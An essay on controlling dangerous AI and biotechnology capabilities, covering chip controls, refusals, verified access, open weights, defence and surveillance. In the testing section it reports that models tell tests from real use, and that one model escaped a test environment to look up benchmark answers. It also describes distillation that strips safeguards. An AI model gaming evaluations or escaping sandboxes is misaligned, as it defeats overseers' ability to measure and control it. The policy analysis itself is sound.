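Harmful knowledge may be easier to separate from useful knowledge in biology than in programming. A model can be good at programming or general science without knowing much about particular germs, but writing good programs requires understanding how they go wrong. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for small models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked the filtered knowledge after a good deal of later training on such text, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering does less to limit an AI agent that can search the internet.

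Filtering also limits legitimate users. A hospital that uses Kimi K3.1 Pro to check its own software gets the weakened version, and a filtered biology model may lack information about the virus a vaccine researcher is studying.

### Chips

The next control point is hardware. The most advanced AI chips come from very few factories, which depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China, at first by limiting their performance. Nvidia, the main designer, responded with chips that fell just within the limits, and the government then tightened the limits. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of one of these chips, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip to approved Chinese customers.

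Chip controls restrict sales by buyer rather than by use. A Chinese university that wants to study cancer is denied the same chips as a military hacking unit, and American suppliers lose income from a blocked sale whatever the buyer intended. The controls also depend on the link between compute and skill, which Kaplan's figures show is weakening. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one.

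Enforcement of chip controls is also imperfect. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. If that is true, the controls didn't prevent a model close to the best American ones, though they may have delayed it. AI companies disagree about the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic supports chip controls and OpenAI no longer does.

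### Testing before release

A developer can test a model before letting anyone else use it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies have said in advance which model skills they would consider intolerable without strong enough safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has set two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

This is better than a compute threshold because it is based on the skill itself. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous skill could go unnoticed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited such a loophole when it broke out of a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

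Test results also don't determine what to do about a skill that is both valuable and dangerous. If they show that a model is excellent at finding flaws, the developer learns that the decision is important but still has to make it. Users have to wait in the meantime, and a small developer may not be able to afford the testing that a large one can.

### Refusals and verified access

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and add separate programs called classifiers that block suspicious conversations. These safeguards work fairly well when the request itself reveals harmful intent, but badly when attackers and defenders ask for the same thing and attackers are rare.

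Suppose a model gets a million requests about software flaws, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of the rest would block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so roughly 99% of blocked requests would be legitimate. Adjusting the filter to reduce one kind of error would increase the other. Real classifiers for security work are unlikely to be even this accurate, because the request often doesn't contain the evidence needed to identify an attacker.

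Verified access gives developers evidence about who the user is, which the request alone may not reveal. OpenAI introduced one such scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. A security researcher who proves her identity and explains her work can then request help that the model would refuse to give an unverified user. In April, Anthropic went further by offering Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws first.

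Verifying who users are seems to be the most promising of the control points for hacking, since it leaves the skill available to people who need it. But users give up some privacy, and large American companies can prove who they are much more easily than a volunteer in Nigeria who maintains a small but widely used program, or a teenager learning the trade. Verification also doesn't stop trusted employees who misuse their access or criminals who steal an account.

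Refusals and verified access protect only the model they are attached to. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, and the copy can gain the skills without the safeguards. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic's Fable. A model's hidden reasoning is especially useful for such copying. OpenAI tried to recover it from its own models and reports that the success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra after it strengthened its defences. Even with that route closed, a copy can still learn a lot from ordinary answers.

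### Withholding a model

The bluntest control is to withhold a model or delay its release. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with strong safeguards that Mowshowitz describes as controversial in *AI #172*.

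For those months, a few selected organisations had the best available tool for checking their software, while most legitimate users did not. The delay was useful if those organisations repaired flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, but it could help only for a limited time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a company that withholds a model for longer may hold back defenders more than attackers.

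### Should developers publish the weights?

Controls on use stop working once a model's weights are public. Users can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and nobody checks their identity when they run it on a private computer. Forkast points out that Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights can run on machines with no internet connection, where nobody can monitor how the model is used. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

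Moonshot defends its release on two grounds. The first is that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that security experts rarely look at. This is a good point, especially for organisations that can't send confidential code or patient records to an American company. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model closely, and they keep a handful of companies from controlling a technology that everyone may come to depend on.

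The second reason is that Kimi K3.1 Pro adds little to what attackers already have. In its launch statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot said it doesn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says the model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash also scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, with 85.7%.

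It is right to ask what a release adds, but the comparison with closed models understates the risk from Moonshot's release, because closed developers can train their models to refuse requests, monitor use and ban users. The principle also sets no limit on total risk. Each time a closed model improves, an open one may follow a few months later, and each open developer can cite the others to justify its release. The total increase in risk can be large even if each step looks small, as the jump from 33% to 81% in one generation suggests.

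The US government has mostly avoided restricting open weights. A study required by Biden's 2023 order concluded in July 2024 that there wasn't enough evidence for restrictions, and recommended that officials watch for risks and prepare to act. China's draft export controls, proposed in October 2026, would instead ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that look for software flaws. China presumably chose not to ban the second kind because defenders need it.

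On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. The chairmen consider their use a security risk. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

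They worry mainly about depending on China, and their remedies address that dependence but would do little about misuse. A hacker can download Kimi K3.1 Pro whether or not Airbnb uses it, and a strong American open model would be just as available to him. Anyone who thinks open weights are dangerous because of what the model can do has no reason to prefer an American one, except that its developer would be subject to American law before release.

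### Amodei's plan and the Paris Call

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

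The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a voluntary declaration that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents.

| | Amodei's plan | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, if Congress passes it | None |
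| Outside testing | Required | "Where appropriate" |
| Power to stop a model | Government could block training | None |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days | None |
| Reach | Companies under US law | Signatories only; the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign |

Critics usually say the Paris Call is too weak, and they seem to be right. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts could still be useful, since a company that learns of an attack on a rival's model can look for the same attack on its own.

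Amodei's critics disagree with one another. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would be writing rules that suit it. Large companies can bear the cost of resident evaluators more easily than small ones, although a law that applied only to the most advanced models would spare most small companies. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has the opposite worry that the standard of safety Anthropic is trying to set is "woefully inadequate".

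Tech Trenches focuses on Anthropic's voluntary measures. The company says it delayed its next big training run from November to January, and that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Outsiders never saw the original date and can't see the new one. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day rule, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. These are fair criticisms of a promise, and also a reason to want the evaluators and legal powers in Amodei's proposed law.

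Neither proposal would have stopped the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot is in Beijing, outside the reach of Congress, and the Chinese government didn't sign the Paris Call.

### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a nearly identical "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected.

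The 2023 order's drafters had to set a threshold before anybody knew which models would be dangerous, and within three years it was missing many of the important models. Better forecasting might not have prevented this. Pachocki writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that nobody could predict the pretraining loss at which the recent skills in hacking and mathematics would appear.

The Chinese open-weight models show how hard it is to control a technology after it has spread. The House chairmen warn that removing these models from American companies' products would take years, even though the models became popular only recently. The problem goes beyond expense, because no one can recall copies of the weights once they are published.

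Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. By that standard, staged access is much better than either publishing a model's weights or banning the model. A company can start with a few verified users, learn from their experience, and then admit more users or revoke access depending on whether anything goes wrong. If it publishes the weights, it can still learn from what happens but can no longer withdraw access. The same reasoning supports keeping open weights legal for models found harmless in testing, since a ban would destroy a useful industry that might be hard to rebuild.

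Staged access works only while every developer with a comparable model uses it. The first to publish its model makes staged access ineffective for all of them, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot itself described the remaining lead as a matter of months.

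## Can defence keep pace, or are surveillance and restraint needed?

If rivals can copy a dangerous capability within months, controlling access to it protects people only temporarily. Societies could also try to defend against attacks, to watch people closely enough to stop attacks before they happen, or to avoid developing the most dangerous technologies. Defence is the least controversial of these, so it matters how much protection it can provide.

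### More effort on both sides

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. One common measure is how much an attacker must spend to beat a defender who has spent a given amount. If it takes $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the defender has the advantage. Some definitions treat this ratio as fixed, but *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that it can change just because both sides invest more.

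One of their two main examples is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* = 10 unknown flaws. An attacker and a defender search separately and at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. The defender repairs whatever they find, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If the attacker's effort is *A* and the defender's is *D*, and neither is above 10, the expected number of usable flaws is

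*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because when each has found only a few, they have probably found different ones. Further searching eventually helps the defender, who has fewer flaws left to miss.

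Defenders are worse off midway through this process than the averages suggest, because one usable flaw is often enough to break in. When each side has found one flaw, the attacker has a 90% chance of holding at least one that is usable. The chance is still 90% when each side has found nine, so in this example nearly all the safety comes from repairing the last flaw.

The pattern depends on the defender eventually being able to cover everything. France's fortifications on the German border, the Maginot Line, did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed it. Missile defence probably works differently. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average, one missile in a salvo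 of 10 gets through, and 10 in a salvo of 100. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough to block every path.

### Can defenders find the last flaw?

AI lets attackers and defenders search software for flaws much more thoroughly, so a lot depends on whether defenders can get past the dangerous middle. One way to do this for some kinds of flaw is *formal verification*, in which a programmer proves mathematically that a program can't fail in a certain way, rather than looking for flaws one at a time.

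The main obstacle to verifying software has been the labour required. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took experts about 20 person-years. AI may greatly reduce this labour, because a model can write the proof and a separate program can check it. But a proof covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to rule out. An attacker can still look for another kind of flaw or steal an employee's password.

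Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model also leaves out the time between finding a flaw and repairing it. Repairs need testing, because a faulty update can do a lot of damage. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. That update was meant to help detect attacks, not to repair a flaw, but a hurried repair could fail in the same way. Defenders therefore have to choose between leaving a known flaw open while they test the repair and installing it immediately, which may break something.

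One reason for optimism, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe, is that people who use similar tools may find similar flaws. If both sides in the example found the same five flaws, the attacker would have nothing left to use. This favours defenders who get a new model early and can install repairs quickly. Defenders don't have that advantage everywhere yet, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network in every run, although nobody was responding to alarms. Software still looks like the best case for defence in the long run, because each program has a limited number of flaws and its owner can change it.

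### Defending against germs

People can't quickly patch their immune systems, and there are far too many possible pathogens to develop a vaccine against each. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests that defenders should look for measures that work against many pathogens, so that they don't have to predict which one they will face.

Several proposals published in the summer of 2026 do this. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report from August, recommends a national monitoring system that would test wastewater and read all the genetic material in samples, so that it could spot unfamiliar germs as well as expected ones. For the response, it proposes:

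- a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, modelled on a scheme under which airlines lend aircraft to the armed forces
- permanent clinical-trial teams at major hospitals, with contracts agreed in advance
- prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause an epidemic, along with protective equipment and tests.

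Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, there are about a thousand times as many after 30 days. A system that raised the alarm a month sooner could let health workers deal with 100 cases instead of 100,000.

In the report, *resilience* means the ability to limit the harm from an incident and recover quickly. It is also meant to deter attackers by giving them less reason to expect success. This could work on a government that wants a military advantage, but is less likely to work on the few people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". The better argument for resilience measures is that they reduce harm whatever the cause, including laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

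A biological attack is harder to trace than a missile strike because the attacker would probably release the germs secretly. A workshop summary from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, CGSR (2026), therefore treats timely detection and attribution as central to deterrence. The Belfer Center wants a library of the traces that genetic engineering leaves, to help investigators identify the laboratory a germ came from. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends using AI for forensics, disease monitoring and developing treatments.

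None of this is a complete defence. RAND (2026) identifies nine safeguards, from managed access to AI tools to rapid outbreak response, and concludes that no single one is enough. If nine safeguards each stopped 30% of attacks independently, only 4% would get past all of them. But a group that could get past one would probably be better than average at getting past the others, so the real figure would be higher. RAND also warns that some safeguards will take years to build and that several become less effective if the United States acts alone.

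CGSR concludes that people will have to accept some biological insecurity and manage it. That is reasonable if good defences keep the worst outbreak to thousands of deaths, but much harder to accept if one failure could kill a billion people.

### Developing the protection first

*Differential technology development* means trying to get protective technologies ready before the dangerous ones they protect against. Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protection. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology, as a code lock on a nuclear weapon does. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the dangerous technology, as seat belts do. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power can when it replaces coal.

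The order of inventions can matter a great deal even if people eventually make all of them. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Encryption is a current example. A full-scale quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption systems now in use, so the National Security Agency, Google and others are working to replace them before anybody builds one.

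Persistent investment can also make a protective technology much cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever sold has doubled, and ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90%. Protective research also has a political advantage. The dynamic behind the unilateralist's curse is helpful here, because a good project can go ahead even if only one of many funders backs it.

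The main objection is that the strategy requires people to recognise which technologies are dangerous, and they often can't. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book to develop stealth bombers. Sandberg replies that foresight is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Long before they built any nuclear weapons, physicists knew that these would be far more destructive than ordinary ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

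Protective work can also be dual-use. Scientists have proposed vaccines that would spread by themselves through wild animals and stop diseases before they reach people, but these vaccines would be engineered viruses. A purely defensive missile shield can be dangerous between rival states, because a country that could stop every missile fired in retaliation could attack without much fear. This is close to Bostrom's "safe first strike".

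A small improvement in defence may not help states either. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offence has a middling advantage, because deterrence then requires large and expensive arsenals. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and smaller. A shift towards defence could therefore leave both states worse off if it only reduced a very large offensive advantage to a middling one. The model doesn't cover terrorists or accidents, where any reduction in the chance of harm is welcome.

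The safest projects to speed up are probably those that protect people without anyone having to create or describe a new threat. Air filters, masks and wastewater monitoring meet this standard fairly well, but experiments that make a virus more dangerous to prepare for it do not.

### The high-tech panopticon

Better defences might still fail against something as destructive and easy to make as the "easy nukes". Bostrom argues that a general solution to such dangers would require two new powers. One is *preventive policing* good enough to stop almost any individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.

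Policing is mainly for lone attackers, and governance is for dangers such as a first strike that would be safe for the attacker, which no country can remove by monitoring its own citizens. Some threats would need both. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

Bostrom illustrates the first power with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police.

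He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that would be $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about falling prices rather than an estimate of today's cost, but it is plausible that money may not be the obstacle. He thinks the system might even pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

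False alarms would be a bigger problem. Suppose one person in a million would destroy civilisation, as Bostrom guesses, which makes 8,000 people worldwide. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 each day, it would flag 80,000 innocent people a day, ten times the number of real plotters. Bostrom expects that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

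### Could the cure be worse?

Bostrom himself raises the most serious objection, which is that such powers could create a tyranny or make an existing one permanent. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control how everyone lives. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that people could live differently. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

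A tyranny that never ended would be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would permanently lose its potential. The choice therefore resembles the asteroid-deflection dilemma. Suppose a panopticon cut the chance of a civilisation-ending attack this century from 5% to 1%, but created a 5% chance of permanent global tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the total risk would rise to about 6%. Nobody knows the real figures, but a case for the panopticon has to count both the risk it reduces and the risk it creates.

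Waiting to build a surveillance system until the danger is clear might avoid an unnecessary risk of tyranny. Bostrom replies that the system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. He suggests building it in advance, leaving most of it switched off, and requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it. This would make abuse harder at first. But the protection would last only as long as those bodies stayed independent, and a ruler who gained control of the system would be well placed to end their independence.

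Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppression radicalises people, so creeping totalitarianism could increase the number who want to destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Aum Shinrikyo and the Columbine attackers came from democracies, so oppression isn't the only source of such people.

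Ćirković would rather map the space of possible technologies, find the dangerous ones in advance and steer away from them. He compares this to a good mechanic knowing which parts of a car are likely to fail. But mechanics learn that from cars that have broken down, and nobody has experience of technologies that don't exist. A good map would also be an information hazard, because it would show attackers where to look.

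The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the threat from small groups is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. The post quotes Sandberg, who found that assault rifles and nuclear bombs have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

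This is a good reply to the claim that the death toll already shows the trend, but it is weaker as a forecast, because a germ that one person could make would not show up in the data until somebody released it. AISI's tests in 2026 show a rapid increase in what a person with a few hundred dollars could do to a computer network, although breaking into a network is very different from killing millions of people.

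Hanson also warns that extreme cases make bad law. For each unlikely disaster that more government might prevent, somebody can imagine another that it might cause, and the two are hard to weigh against each other. He wants researchers to look for new dangers of strong governance as carefully as Bostrom looks for new benefits. That seems fair, since Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the downsides in his paper.

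Narrower monitoring is easier to justify. Bostrom's more modest suggestions include background checks for people who work in certain laboratories, better tracking of key equipment, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA so that customers don't need their own machines. These measures target a dangerous activity instead of a whole population. They would miss a danger that came from somewhere unexpected, but people would give up far less freedom if the danger never appeared.

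### Von Neumann's case against prohibition

Societies could avoid much of this monitoring if they never developed the dangerous technology. Von Neumann called this a "pseudosolution" and gave four reasons in 1955:

1. The parts of science and technology depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, stopping one would mean stopping all of them.
2. Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to keep them apart for long. He thought that attempts to separate secret military science from open science succeeded for perhaps five years, and that a division into useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten.
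3. Harmful techniques have military value, so a country that breaks a ban gains an advantage over those that obey it. The ban would need worldwide enforcement.
4. Industrial civilisation would not accept such limits unless the feared disasters had already happened. Even the Second World War had not destroyed its faith in technology.

The third reason is the strongest. Von Neumann added that an authority able to enforce a worldwide ban could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. This challenges Bostrom's proposal of strong global governance as the solution. The objection doesn't prove that governments can't build such an authority, but it suggests that a ban can't let them avoid solving their international problems.

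Von Neumann would have preferred to end war as an instrument of policy, though he doubted that people's revulsion against it would last. Failing that, he saw no safeguard except a long series of small, correct decisions. This is sensible advice for problems that build up slowly, but it helps little with a discovery where the first mistake can't be corrected.

### When people have held back

Governments have restricted technologies more often than his argument implies. The table draws mainly on Sandberg, who reviewed successful and failed bans.

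| Technology | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser weapons | A 1995 protocol banned them before any army had used them in battle; armies have since developed lasers that dazzle | Few armies wanted them |
| Weather as a weapon | A 1977 treaty banned serious hostile changes to the environment, and no useful weapon has appeared | Cloud seeding in the Vietnam War had worked poorly |
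| Human reproductive cloning | Most countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep | Very little demand |
| Online gambling in the United States | A 2006 law stopped banks from handling payments and limited the market | Authorities could regulate the banks |
| Research that destroys human embryos | The United States banned federal funding in 1996, but states and companies paid instead | Other funders wanted the work |
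| Recreational drugs | Production remains widespread despite decades of bans | Strong demand and small, hidden laboratories |

The weather treaty covers a technology that von Neumann expected states to exploit as soon as they could. It is only a partial counterexample to his prediction, because armies gave up something that barely worked. The embryo case shows that a funding ban that leaves private money alone can slow a field down but can't end work that other people are willing to pay for. The 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research has the same limit.

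Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in private, when the rewards are high, or when many parties are involved. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. But research and business are easier to restrain than criminal use, because scientists need funding and companies fear lawsuits.

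Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves without a law requiring it. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year. The group was small, its members knew one another, and the pause was short. Szilard had less success when he asked physicists to keep their research on nuclear fission secret before the Second World War. Some agreed, but others wanted to publish their own work or thought science should always be open. The call for a halt to work on mirror organisms looks more like the 1974 case, since few people yet have anything to lose by stopping.

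Von Neumann was therefore too pessimistic about technologies that few people want, but closer to the truth about very useful ones, which are the main concern of the dual-use argument. Restraint can still help with these by delaying them while defences are developed. Suppose a new technology carries a 2% chance of catastrophe each year until a defence is ready in ten years. The total risk is 18%. If governments delay the technology by five years and the defence still arrives on schedule, the risk falls to 10%, even though the ban eventually fails. Bostrom points out that even a month's delay could matter if the monthly risk were high enough.

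The same reasoning lies behind proposals to slow AI, but it works only if the delay doesn't also slow defence. In biology, defensive work can often continue without the dangerous research, since engineers can improve air filters while nobody makes a new virus. Separating them is much harder in software, because defenders need the same skill at finding flaws that makes a model dangerous.
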